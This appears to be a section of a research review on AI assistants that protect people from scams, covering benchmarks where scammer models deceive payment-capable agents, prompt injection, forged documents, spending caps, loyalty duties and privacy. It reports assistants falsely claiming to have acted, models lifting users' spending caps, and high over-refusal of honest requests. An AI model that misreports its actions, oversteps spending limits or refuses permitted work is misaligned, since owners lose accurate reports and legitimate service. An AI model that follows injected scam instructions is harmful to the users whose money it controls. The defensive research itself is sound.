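Another proposal is to have a weaker model rewrite a more persuasive model's messages before the user reads them, keeping the meaning but removing the flattery, urgency and emotional language. The weaker model could also rewrite the user's messages, so that the more persuasive model learns less about the person it is trying to influence. The idea comes from work on protecting AI companies' employees from the models they test, but it would suit a personal assistant that filters incoming messages.

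*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that paraphrasing would work best against persuasion that depends on how a message presents information. Paraphrasing would do little against lies, bribes or good arguments, because these depend on the content, which a paraphrase is supposed to preserve. A neutral paraphrase of the call Del Mastro received would still have included the claim that a cartel was holding her daughter.

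Experiments on detecting manipulation also support this. When Jiang and colleagues had a model paraphrase the exploitative replies, their detectors recognised the paraphrases almost as well as the originals, even when the paraphrases avoided telltale phrases such as "given your". The exploitation was mostly in the reasoning, so a customer who read the paraphrase would still have seen the argument that being short of money was a reason to take the smaller sum. The slant that Giannouris and colleagues measured is a better target for rewriting. A rewriter could remove the word "just" and put the drawbacks first, though this means reordering the message as well as rewording it.

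Shortening persuasive messages might help more than rewriting them in a neutral tone. The AI persuaders tested by Hackenburg and colleagues lost their lead over expert debaters when they had to keep to a human's pace and message length. A rewriter that condensed a 300-word reply to its two main claims would give the user time to check them. No one seems to have tested shortening as a defence, and it would also shorten honest explanations that people need in full.

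Neutral language has drawbacks for the user too. Patients can judge how serious an illness is from a doctor's alarm, and a flat summary might lead them to put off treatment. People who turn to a chatbot for comfort would get a neutral summary instead. A weaker model may also make mistakes when rewriting and drop an important condition, such as the age limit on a drug.

A rewriter would also hide evidence of manipulation. One participant in the DISARM interviews had "the feeling that it was trying to push me" before the labels explained why. Someone who read only polite summaries of a manipulative adviser's messages would have no such feeling, and might trust the adviser more. The rewriter would have more power than a warden, because the user would see only its version of the adviser's words.

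Most of these problems become less serious if the user keeps the original message and asks for a neutral version when it feels like pressure. The user could then compare the two and see what the tone had added.

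## Whether the defending assistant can itself be deceived

An assistant that can pay bills or open a password manager gives fraudsters a target besides its owner. In two simulations from November 2026, scammers got money or private data out of every AI model they tried, succeeding in 7% to 94% of attempts depending on the model. The models that resisted best also turned away many honest people. These failures do less damage if the assistant can only advise, or if software outside the model limits what the assistant can pay.

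### Scams aimed at the agent

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI models as personal assistants to a fictional user. Each model could use more than 30 simulated apps to ring the user's relatives, search the web, look up accounts and passwords, and transfer money. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played the scammer and could reach the assistant only by sending it messages. It followed scripts the researchers wrote with advice from anti-fraud specialists, and in one it posed as a mother whose husband had just gone to hospital. An attack succeeded if the assistant sent money or gave away sensitive data.

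The 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, had four levels of difficulty:

1. The scammer knows almost nothing about the user, and the assistant can check the story. If it rings the real mother, she says that she is fine.
2. The scammer knows basic facts, such as relatives' names, and the assistant can still check.
3. The scammer knows private details, such as medical records, and the relatives don't answer.
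4. The scammer knows the same details, and accomplices answer the calls and confirm the story.

In Chinese, the attack success rate ranged from 16.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 to 84.3% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. In the English tests, which did not include GPT-6, it ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. Against GPT-5.4, 18.1% of the Chinese scams and 43.1% of the English ones succeeded. The two sets used different stories and apps, so language may not explain the whole gap, but a good score in one country is weak evidence of a good score in another.

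The assistants seldom checked the scammer's claims, although their instructions told them to verify suspicious requests through independent channels. In Chinese, they checked an average of about 14.5% of the claims they could have verified, and no model reached 32% in either language. Attacks succeeded much more often from level three onwards. He and colleagues attribute this to the loss of independent checks, but the scammer also knew far more at that level. Since the assistants rarely checked even when they could, the extra knowledge probably mattered too.

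Checking with someone else also fails if that person is working with the scammer. In one English conversation, DeepSeek-v4 contacted all five available sources, but accomplices controlled every one, and the model sent the scammer $6,550 in six payments. Few real criminals could answer a daughter's own phone, so ringing her is still good advice, but an assistant shouldn't assume that every confirmation is independent.

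### Claims to have acted

An ungrounded action claim is an assistant's false statement that it has done something, such as that it has called the police. Plans and promises don't count. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, made 195 such claims in 160 Chinese conversations, while GPT-6 made 54.

He and colleagues conclude that much of Opus 4.6's apparent safety came from its false claims. An assistant that only pretends to send money loses nothing, but only by luck. Resisting scams did not depend on false claims, since GPT-5.4 made only 64 and gave in about half as often. The assistants made these claims to scammers, and a person might well bluff a scammer about calling the police.

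The same claim could do serious harm if it reached the owner, who would then see no need to call the police. In a separate test with honest requests, no model made more than six false claims in 40 conversations, so models may make them mainly under pressure. A designer can reduce the danger by showing the owner the phone's log of calls and payments instead of the assistant's account of them.

### What a defence costs

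In one experiment, the assistant's instructions included five extra safety rules, such as verifying the other person's identity before any transfer and never entering passwords on outside pages. These rules reduced GPT-5.4's failure rate in Chinese from 18.1% to 0.6%. But when the scammer's messages also contained a prompt injection, GPT-5.4 failed 45.0% of the time even with the rules. In English, the rules made almost no difference against injection (it failed 70.6% of the time with them and 72.5% without).

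Much of GPT-5.4's good score came from over-refusal, meaning that it refused honest requests even after checks had confirmed them. The researchers wrote 40 honest requests in each language, each with a real contact asking for a reasonable sum. In Chinese, GPT-5.4 refused 45.0% of them without the safety rules and 55.0% with them. It completed only 27.5% in both cases.

The researchers' other defence, META-SEA, trains the model itself. An attacker model invents scams, tries them on the defender and keeps notes on what worked, so that its next scams are harder. The defender gains points for checking a claim and loses them for sending money or opening passwords. Two-fifths of the training conversations are honest requests, so the defender can't do well by refusing everyone. The training reduced Qwen3-8B's failure rate from 84.3% to 38.8%, and the trained model still completed 87.5% of honest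 requests. It checked most of them first and refused 5%.

The table gives the results for the Chinese tasks.

| Assistant | Scams that succeeded | Scams that succeeded with prompt injection | Honest requests completed | Honest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety rules | 0.6% | 45.0% | 27.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
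| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 100% | 0% |
| GLM-5 with safety rules | 36.9% | 50.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B after META-SEA | 38.8% | 51.3% | 87.5% | 5.0% |

Opus 4.6 did better against scams that included an injection, perhaps because the planted instruction made the scam easier to recognise. GPT-5.4 did far worse. A developer who tests only one kind of attack could therefore pick the wrong model.

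META-SEA achieved the best balance for a model small enough to run on a user's own computer. Its training excluded the test scams, but the same attacker model wrote the training scams and played the scammer in the test, so a different attacker might do better against it. A failure rate of 38.8% is also far too high for software with access to a bank account.

### Forged pictures and documents

Real scammers also send photographs, invoices and links. *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a companion benchmark, gave the scammer forged images, documents, websites, apps and videos, and tested seven newer models on 608 tasks. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 7.1% of cases and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 34.5%.

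To isolate the effect of the forgeries, the researchers ran 86 of the level-three scenarios with and without them. Forgeries raised the average attack success rate from 19.9% to 29.2%, and six of the seven models did worse. This happened even though the assistants verified 65.1% of the claims they could have checked, up from 54.7% without forgeries. They also took longer to recognise the scam, doing so at turn 37 on average instead of turn 21, in conversations of up to 40 turns.

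More checking may have failed to help because much of what the assistants examined came from the scammer. In one task, the scammer posed as the user's wife, proposed a family holiday, and made a screenshot, a brochure, a website and an app to support the offer. GPT-5.6 Sol found that the details in all four matched and paid $2,400 through the app.

Agreement between sources is good evidence only if the sources are independent. Even one unreliable source may be enough to mislead a weak model. Boots (2026), in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, tested a four-billion-parameter model on reports that all relied on one unsupported claim. The model wrongly treated the claim as verified 75.0% of the time when the reports came from one publisher and 78.3% when they came from several, a difference that could be due to chance.

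Safety rules reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's failures from 34.5% to 12.3%, but the share of forgeries it failed to identify rose from 62% to 72%. It had become more careful with money but no better at spotting fakes, which may be good enough for the owner. In one run of the holiday scam, the assistant rang the wife four times, got no answer and didn't pay. If the offer had been real, the family would have had to wait until she was free.

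Over-refusal was a problem here too. Claude Opus 5, the hardest model to fool, refused 32.1% of 84 honest requests even though its checks had confirmed them, and completed only 17.9%. Few people would keep an assistant that completed so few honest requests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed 67.9% but gave in to 20.7% of the scams. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on both counts, completing 25.0% of the honest requests and giving in to 34.5% of the scams.

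### Comparing agents with people

Neither benchmark tested people on the same tasks, so they don't show whether an assistant that falls for 17% of these scams is easier or harder to deceive than its owner. Studies of deceptive website designs, such as a pre-ticked expensive delivery option, have mixed results on whether AI agents are easier to steer than people. In *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), these designs steered agents in 60% to 79% of the artificial tasks and people in 31%. *SusBench* (2025) found that 29 people and five agents avoided such designs about equally well. Both studies used 2025 models, and a pre-ticked box is a much simpler trick than a scammer posing as a mother in distress.

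Researchers could test people on the benchmarks' own tasks without deceiving anyone about their own money. Volunteers could play the assistant, with the same simulated apps and fictional employer, and the researchers could count how many paid.

The scams in the benchmarks were also unusual. AI models played the scammers, every message reached the assistant, and conversations could run for dozens of turns. Most real scams are less elaborate, which suggests that the benchmarks overstate the risk. However, a skilled human scammer might do better than the benchmarks suggest. When AI models wrote the scams for SEA, at most 31.3% succeeded against Qwen3-8B, compared with 84.3% of the human-written ones.

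Even a low failure rate adds up over repeated attacks. If an assistant faced one attack of this quality a month, each with a 7.1% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance of at least one succeeding within a year.

### Advice and the power to pay

Payments in these simulations did not need the user's approval, so the results apply to assistants with full authority over someone's money. An assistant that only gives advice can make the same mistake with less harm, because the user still has to act on the advice.

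Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scam fools the assistant one time in ten and its owner one time in five. If their mistakes are independent and the owner heeds every warning, an assistant that only advises will let through one scam in 50, because the scam has to fool them both. An assistant that acts without consulting the owner will let through one in ten. But their mistakes overlap, since a good forgery may fool both of them, and an owner who hears that an invoice looks fine may stop checking it. For an owner who heeds warnings, the true rate with an advising assistant would therefore be somewhere between one in 50 and one in ten.

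Assistants that only give advice have been deceived. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, reports that fraudsters copied the shoe brand Russell & Bromley's website after it closed in 2026, and that ChatGPT listed some of the copies in answers to shoppers. Those shoppers could still notice something odd before paying, whereas a shopping agent with a saved card might have completed the order.

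A warden can also put people off good advice with false alarms, but it can't transfer anyone's savings. It needs to have no access to passwords as well as payments, because some of the SEA assistants took real login details from the password manager and typed them into the scammer's fake page.

An assistant that advises the user instead of making payments itself also avoids the doubt over whether refund rules cover payments by a deceived agent. RUSI points out that the UK's rules define these scams as deceiving "a consumer".

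A serious weakness of advice is that the owner can ignore it. Abigail, who sent more than $81,000 to a man who did not exist, might have dismissed repeated warnings, but an agent that controlled her account could have refused to pay him. A sensible compromise is to let the assistant delay a payment or ring a relative, but not send money on its own. A scammer who fooled such an assistant could at worst hold up an honest payment, which the owner could then release.

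### Caps, delays and confirmation

Some people will still want an agent that can make payments, because it saves them time. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends that developers expect some attacks to succeed and limit the damage. It compares an agent with a customer service worker who often hears false stories and can give refunds only up to a limit that another system enforces. OpenAI says that filters scanning incoming text usually miss sophisticated attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie. The company has also said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

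Spending caps are the simplest limit. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes two real losses that a cap could have reduced to a few hundred dollars. In one, an attacker got about $150,000 in cryptocurrency from a bot with direct access to a wallet. In the other, an agent sent about $450,000, apparently by mistake, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. A cap should limit total spending per day or week, since DeepSeek-v4 lost its $6,550 in six separate payments. The agent must also be unable to lift the cap. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten leading models lifted their users' spending caps when they could read the one-time passwords in the users' email.

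A list of approved payees is stricter. Uchibeke's *APort Vault* (2026) took 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to make an AI payment agent break its rules, and replayed them against 14 models. In the tasks with a fixed list of payees, the models made 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 attempts. When a simple program checked each payee and amount before the money moved, there were no forbidden payments in 69,297 attempts, and more than 25,000 permitted payments still went through. Uchibeke's company develops this kind of check, but the result is easy to explain, because the program doesn't read the scammer's messages and so can't be influenced by them.

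Even without the check, the models failed only about 0.2% of the time, much less often than in SEA. Their instructions were probably easier to apply, because "pay only these accounts" requires less judgment than deciding whether a mother is really in hospital. The attacks were also recorded in advance, so they could not adapt to each model's replies.

A list of approved payees would defeat many scams in which someone impersonates a relative, provided it held the relative's real account number, because a payment to "Mum" would go to her and not to the impostor. The list doesn't help with a first payment to a new plumber or a hospital abroad, and it doesn't show whether the owner wants a particular payment to an approved account. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore recommends enforcing fixed limits as close to the wallet as possible and referring harder judgments to a person.

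Delays and confirmations are how that person gets involved. SEA simulated neither payment delays nor extra identity checks, so it doesn't show how much they would help. A delay is useful only if somebody uses the time to check. Confirmation stops scams that have fooled only the agent. Del Mastro would have confirmed every wire because the caller had deceived her. A large payment to a stranger might therefore also need approval from a second person, such as a relative.

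Users who have to confirm everything will soon tap "yes" without reading. Asking only about new payees and unusually large sums would keep the questions rare. The confirmation screen should take the account name and amount from the bank, because a deceived assistant's summary would probably repeat the scammer's story.

Records of what happened come too late to prevent a loss. According to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Google's payment protocol for agents records what each party saw, but doesn't help someone whose agent bought something they hadn't approved. Revell's *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (2026) reports that a group of global banks fears agents will expose card details and weaken payment security.

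### One flaw, many users

Assistants that run on the same model share its weaknesses, so a message that deceives one may deceive thousands, whereas a con artist who fools one person has to start again with the next. An attacker can test messages on his own account, or on his own copy of an open-weight model, until one works. In SEA the scammer gave up after five refusals in a row, but a real one could return the next day, and an assistant with no record of the earlier attempts would treat him no more cautiously.

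Uchibeke's contest suggests that successful attacks are rare but reusable. Two of 790 sessions produced half of the forbidden payments. But few attacks worked on several models. Of 2,809 attacks, 73 beat at least one of the 14 models and only one beat five. Models from the same company may share more weaknesses. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports a test of only 20 runs, in which Claude Opus 5.5 resisted five of six attempted frauds but proposed a deposit to a fake service in the sixth. Claude Haiku, a smaller model from the same company, made the same mistake.

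The maker of a shared model can fix a flaw for every user at once, which is an advantage over a population of gullible people. But until somebody notices the flaw, every copy remains vulnerable. Gwern's proposed model, fixed to one user, would give attackers a different target each time, though nobody has tested whether it resists prompt injection. It would be cheaper to have a second model from another company review unusual payments. An attacker who knew about the reviewer could try to write a message that fooled both models, but a cap set at the bank would still limit how much he could take.

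## Whose interests the assistant serves and who can get one

Every likely provider of a defensive agent has interests that sometimes conflict with its user's, and American law rarely requires the provider to put the user first. Many people also can't get a defensive agent. Google's call monitor works only on certain phones and is off by default. People over 60 report the largest losses to fraud, but very few of them took part in the experiments on AI help.

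### Each provider's interests

An advertising company earns money from businesses that want to reach its users, and some of those businesses are fraudulent. If its assistant flagged scam adverts on its own platform, the company would lose revenue from those advertisers and embarrass itself. But it also has a reason to protect users, since people who lose their savings may leave. Its assistant will probably be strict about messages from strangers and lenient about paid adverts. Outsiders could test this by showing the assistant the same scam advert on its maker's platform and on a rival's.

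A phone maker's interests are close to the user's during a scam call, because good protection helps to sell phones. Their interests conflict over who gets that protection, because the company can reserve it for new models to encourage upgrades and decides which outside apps may access call audio. Google makes phones, sells advertising and develops AI models, so several of these conflicts apply to it at once.

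A bank that has to refund scam victims, as British banks do, saves money whenever its assistant stops a scam. But a customer who ignores a warning can lose her refund, so the bank also gains from sending many warnings, including vague ones about honest payments. The customer would have trouble knowing whether a warning was meant to protect her or the bank. Banks also sell investments, and a bank's assistant might judge a rival's fund more harshly than the bank's own.

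A personal assistant and the chatbot it watches may run on the same developer's models. Wachowiak and colleagues used Google models for both the advisers and the warden in their experiment, which is harmless in a study. But if a real broker's chatbot and the client's warden ran on the same company's model, the warden would be warning the client about one of that company's paying customers.

A government earns no commissions, and it bears some of the cost when citizens lose their savings. But it is a poor judge of political persuasion, because it could label its critics' arguments as manipulation. People also sometimes need help dealing with the government itself, as the Washington residents who spoke to Pentland's team did with their city. A government therefore seems better suited to running a scam helpline than to running an assistant that reads people's messages.

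### What "loyal by design" would require

A nonprofit that depends on its members has fewer conflicts of interest than any of these providers, and Consumer Reports wants to help build agents of that kind. It takes its idea of loyalty from the law of agency, under which someone who agrees to act for another person must follow that person's directions and put their interests first. Software can't agree to anything, so Consumer Reports applies the duty to the AI together with the organisation that runs it. The organisation would then be responsible for what the AI does.

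Its partner, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, distinguishes a duty of care, which means taking reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm, from a duty of loyalty, which means putting the other person's interests above one's own. An assistant's maker would breach the duty of care if the assistant missed an obvious scam because the maker had barely tested it. The maker would breach the duty of loyalty if the assistant stayed silent because the scammer was one of the maker's advertisers, even if the assistant was good at detecting scams.

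In its account of the 2025 workshop, Consumer Reports lists three arrangements, proposed by the lawyer Diana Stern, that differ in how much of this responsibility the provider accepts. A fiduciary accepts a legal duty to put the user first, a contractor accepts only the duties in its contract, and a technology provider supplies a tool and leaves the risk to the user.

Users can't rely on a promise of loyalty unless someone can check it, so Consumer Reports suggests independent audits and simulations. For example, a tester could ask an agent for the best dishwasher 200 times, with one manufacturer paying a commission in half the runs. If the agent recommended that manufacturer more often in those runs, the commission influenced its advice. The tester would need the provider's cooperation to switch the commission on and off, and a provider with something to hide would probably refuse. The Stanford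 lab also plans to have language models judge loyalty in simulations. Those judges would need to see the payments, because AI judges that lacked the source material did little better than guessing in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues.

Some of this work has gone beyond workshops. The Loyal Agents Initiative's *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (2026) offers test scenarios that anyone can rerun to see whether an agent honours the duties in its contract. Consumer Reports has published a standard with nine principles for AI in consumer finance. A "Loyal Agent" trustmark is still only an idea, on which Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* invites comments. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* says that people from Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa attended a second workshop. Their support would help a standard spread, but it would also give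 them a say in how strict the standard is.

The planned prototypes are for shopping and returns, not for stopping fraud. Consumer Reports intends to concentrate on "happy paths", in which everything works as intended, and to add other cases later. This is a normal way to build software, but it leaves out scams at first, so good results from these prototypes would be weak evidence that assistants can protect people from criminals.

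### What the law requires

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Designing Loyalty* (2026) says that developers currently have no obligation to disclose conflicts of interest in their AI agents. It recommends a duty of loyalty, especially in areas such as finance and healthcare. According to the news site Forkast, the brief argues that disclosure would not be enough, because users can't easily see conflicts such as secret affiliate fees. In the experiment with sponsored products, fewer than half of the shoppers reported noticing any promotion even when a label announced it, which supports this argument.

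Existing law covers part of the problem. Registered investment advisers in the United States owe their clients a fiduciary duty, even when software gives the advice. A company that promised loyalty while secretly taking commissions could face legal action for deceiving consumers, but a company can avoid that risk by making no such promise. The Loyal Agents Initiative surveyed the consumer terms of leading AI models and found that none expressly accepted or disclaimed a duty of loyalty, but the terms left the risk with users.

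In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, an early version for comment that has no legal force. According to Forkast, it would give agents' providers duties similar to a fiduciary's, including a duty of care, which users could not sign away. The ban on signing them away matters because few people read the terms they accept.

### Whether a website can shut out a user's agent

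An assistant loyal to its user is of little use on a website that blocks it. In the leading American case, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an Assistant that can use a customer's Amazon account to find and buy products. Amazon alleged that the Assistant broke Amazon's terms of service and did not identify itself as an AI. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

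In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems. She found that it had probably broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, because customers' permission did not replace Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how Perplexity's Assistant works. The Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Those servers never contact Amazon directly, so the court concluded that the customer was the one visiting the site and that the Assistant was only a tool.

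Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price for the customer, but the court found its evidence weak. One judge wrote in the opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The court rejected a further request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

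The same reasoning would probably protect a warden that reads a shop's chat window on its user's screen. It might not protect an agent that runs in a data centre and connects to the shop's servers itself, because the court suggested that different facts could change the result. The ruling is also preliminary and covers only the federal law and its Californian counterpart. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes that footnote in his comments on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, and asks whether Amazon could now sue the users. It would be simpler for a shop to close a customer's account, which might lead most people to switch their agent off.

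The ruling also doesn't require a website to make itself readable to agents, or a phone maker to let another company's app listen to calls.

### Reading private conversations

To recognise a romance scam, an assistant may have to read weeks of affectionate messages. The sender may be honest and has not agreed to have them read, and the user cannot consent on the sender's behalf. The harm to the sender depends on where the assistant runs and what data it stores.

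Software that runs on the phone and stores nothing does little harm. A cloud service sends the conversation to a company, which could keep it, lose it in a data breach or have to hand it to a court. Adnan and colleagues add that a company can change its data storage rules after people have come to depend on its service. They therefore built their scam detector from open-weight models, so that someone could run it on their own servers.

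Running a scam detector on the phone keeps calls private, but it used to mean accepting much lower accuracy. While developing SCRIPTMIND, Kim and colleagues tested three language models small enough for a phone. Without special training, the models classified between 48% and 58% of Korean calls correctly, about as well as guessing. After training on scam calls, two of them reached 91% and 94%, similar to the 90% GPT-4o got without such training. A trained model several times larger, suited to an office server, reached 98% and wrongly flagged about 2% of honest calls, compared with about 12% for those two phone-sized models. Training made up for much of the difference in size, but only for one kind of scam, in which callers pose as prosecutors.

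Running the model locally doesn't keep everything private. A scam message may contain a link with a code unique to the recipient, and checking that link with an outside service can reveal who received it. Adnan and colleagues therefore open suspicious links in a browser on their own system. But opening a link contacts the scammer's server, which may show the scammer that the message reached somebody. Their system also sends company names to an outside search service.

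An assistant's memory can also be unfair to the people who write to its user. The detector by Adnan and colleagues keeps a running summary that is in effect a file on the sender. An honest woman on a dating site could be described as a probable fraudster in a file on a stranger's phone, with no chance to correct it. Deleting the summary once the user decides to trust the sender would reduce this risk.

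Recording laws also constrain these assistants. US federal law lets one person on a call record it without telling the other, but California and some other states require everyone's consent if the call is confidential. It is less clear how these laws apply to software that analyses a call and keeps nothing. Google's Scam Detection beeps regularly to give the other person notice, and someone who keeps talking after hearing the beep has arguably consented. A company that analysed calls on its own servers would be in a weaker legal position, because a caller could argue that the company itself was listening. The beep also alerts a scammer to the monitoring, and he can then ask his victim to move to another app.

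In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025), the security specialist Bruce Schneier argues that, as well as secrecy, the data an assistant relies on needs integrity, meaning that it is accurate and nobody has tampered with it. He says that today's assistants work from incomplete and outdated information about their users, who have no standard way to correct it. He proposes keeping each person's data in a store separate from any AI model. The owner would decide which model may see which parts, could withdraw that permission, and could look up who had read what.

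Schneier distinguishes attacks that read the data from attacks that change it. The second kind could be worse for a defensive agent. If a criminal replaced the daughter's phone number in the stored data, an assistant that rang her to check a kidnapping story would reach an accomplice. Schneier would therefore require strong checks on who can alter the data and a way to prove that it is accurate.

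A separate store could also make assistants more loyal, because people could change providers without losing their history. The Stanford lab plans to build a prototype of the Human Context Protocol, a proposed standard for letting different AI models use such data. Schneier works for Inrupt, which develops this kind of technology, so he has a stake in the idea, but the argument doesn't depend on his company's version.

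The store would not help someone a scammer had already convinced. For example, a frightened parent would probably open it if the caller demanded it. It would also hold friends' emails and texts, so it doesn't solve the problem of people who never agreed to have their messages stored. Schneier wants it to offer detailed control and be easy to use, which is hard because most people don't want to review permissions every week.

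### Availability, price and defaults

Google's Scam Detection for calls works on Pixel phones in 12 countries, including the US, the UK, India and Japan. In early 2026 Google extended it to Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones in the US. Those phones start at $899.99, and the feature works only in English, according to Android Authority's *Google's Scam Detection is now on the Galaxy S26* (2026). Android Authority thinks older Samsung phones could support it too, because Samsung's recent expensive phones already run the AI model behind it. Scam Detection for text messages is available in more than 20 countries, but its most advanced version, which is better at recognising slow romance scams, runs only on a few recent phones. None of these features work on landlines.

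Other protections cost less. Anyone with internet access can paste a suspicious message into a free chatbot. Singapore offers a free government-backed app, ScamShield, which blocks calls and filters texts from numbers linked to scams and lets users check a suspicious message or link. People without a smartphone can ring the ScamShield helpline. These services reach far more people than a feature on one make of phone, and they don't require anyone to monitor calls. But users must suspect something before they ask for a check, and filters based on known numbers may miss a criminal who uses a new one.

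The call monitor is off by default, which also limits its reach. Google says that Scam Detection helps millions of people, but the version for texts is on by default, and Google doesn't say how many people have turned on the version for calls. Leaving the call monitor off until the owner chooses it respects the privacy of owners and callers, but it also means that the owners most likely to have it on are those who have heard about phone scams and know their way around the settings. A compromise would be to describe the feature when someone sets up a new phone and make them choose yes or no, so that they don't need to know about it beforehand. Many older people set up a phone with a relative's help, so this would also be a good time for the family to agree on a code word.

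### The people missing from the experiments

In 2025 Americans aged 60 and over accounted for more than a third of the losses reported to the FBI. The main experiments on AI help against scams and manipulation recruited much younger people.

| Experiment | People | Ages |
|---|---|---|
| SCRIPTMIND's warnings during a simulated call | 90 | 20 to 59 |
| Adnan and colleagues, people without help | 100 | None aged 65 or over |
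| Adnan and colleagues, people with the detector | 45 | Two aged 65 or over |
| Warden | 120 | 18 to 68, average 29.6 |
| DISARM | 488 | 18 to 83, almost 60% aged 26 to 35 |

SCRIPTMIND's participants were spread evenly from their twenties to their fifties, so the upper age limit looks like the researchers' choice. In the other experiments, the age gap may come from how researchers found participants. Wachowiak and colleagues recruited through the website Prolific and accepted only people with a perfect approval record and at least five completed studies. Such people are used to reading instructions on a screen and are probably quicker to notice a private note beside a chat. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* includes some older people, but its results mostly describe adults in their late twenties and early thirties.

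LaRubbio and colleagues interviewed people aged 70 to 94 but did not test an assistant on them. One participant expected to "hit the wrong button at some time". That is a practical worry about Scam Detection, which asks a person who may be frightened to choose between "Not a scam" and "End call" mid-call. A person with the phone at their ear won't see the notification, so they have to hear the alert or feel the vibration.

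It is unclear whether older people would benefit more or less than the volunteers did. They lose more money per scam, so each correct warning would save them more. But in the study by Tan and colleagues, participants over 44 tended to find AI help less useful against romance scams, although the difference was weak and no longer significant after the researchers controlled for other factors. These ratings were a poor guide to how well the help worked. Young participants also rated it lower, yet those who had it recognised scams better than those who did not.

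Young people are at risk too. In that study, participants under 25 were much worse than older ones at recognising fake job offers, perhaps because they had seen fewer real ones. A defensive agent sold mainly as protection for older people would not reach them.

Language also leaves some people out. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which tested warnings about manipulative chatbots, excluded people who did not speak English because its test conversations were in English. Wachowiak and colleagues also required participants to be fluent in English. Someone who has recently moved to the US may find it harder to tell a real tax office letter from a forgery, and can't use the Galaxy's call monitor in their own language.

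Researchers could fill much of the age gap in the evidence with existing methods, by repeating the SCRIPTMIND experiment with people in their seventies and eighties who use their own phones and wear their hearing aids. The experiment could include some calls from real officials, so that researchers could count how many people hung up on those as well as how many ended the scam calls.

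## How restricted release of AI models affects individuals' defences

In 2026 AI developers and the US government repeatedly limited who could use the strongest AI models, mainly to keep them away from hackers. The limits have had little direct effect on defence against scams, because public models can already judge a suspicious call or message. The limits would matter more if criminals or companies had AI that was much more persuasive than the AI people could use to protect themselves.

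### Four kinds of restriction

A developer can offer its strongest model only to chosen partners, make a public model refuse some requests, withhold a generator such as voice-cloning software, or offer a detector only to vetted users. Most restrictions in 2026 were of the first two kinds, but the last two are more closely related to fraud.

In March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from a 15-second recording, but let only a small group of partners use it. Withholding one generator does little to stop criminals who can use another. In Microsoft's staged call-centre test, the people playing fraudsters chose their own voice tools. The restriction also leaves people who want to keep speaking in their own voice after an illness with one fewer tool.

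A withheld generator can also leave detectors unprepared. Shykula and colleagues retrained a video detector on clips from one new generator, and it got much better at spotting fakes from several others. Detector developers can't train on clips they don't have, but a company could avoid this problem by giving them samples from its unreleased generator.

One reason to restrict detectors is that a criminal with unlimited access can keep altering a forged picture until the detector accepts it. In May 2024 OpenAI offered a detector for images from its DALL-E 3 generator to a first group of testers that included research labs and journalism nonprofits. Someone who wanted to check a picture of a parent's new boyfriend had little chance of getting access. Google and LG Uplus let anyone with the right phone use their call monitors, so criminals can also use them to rehearse a script and see when it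 triggers a warning.

### The restrictions of 2026

In February, OpenAI launched a vetting programme that would let users who proved their identity and good faith do riskier security work with its models (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April, the company released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

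In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer the public Claude Mythos Preview, a model better than almost all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase among the partners that could use it for defence, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

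A week later, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards that blocked risky requests about hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners. Three days later, Anthropic shut off both in response to a government order.

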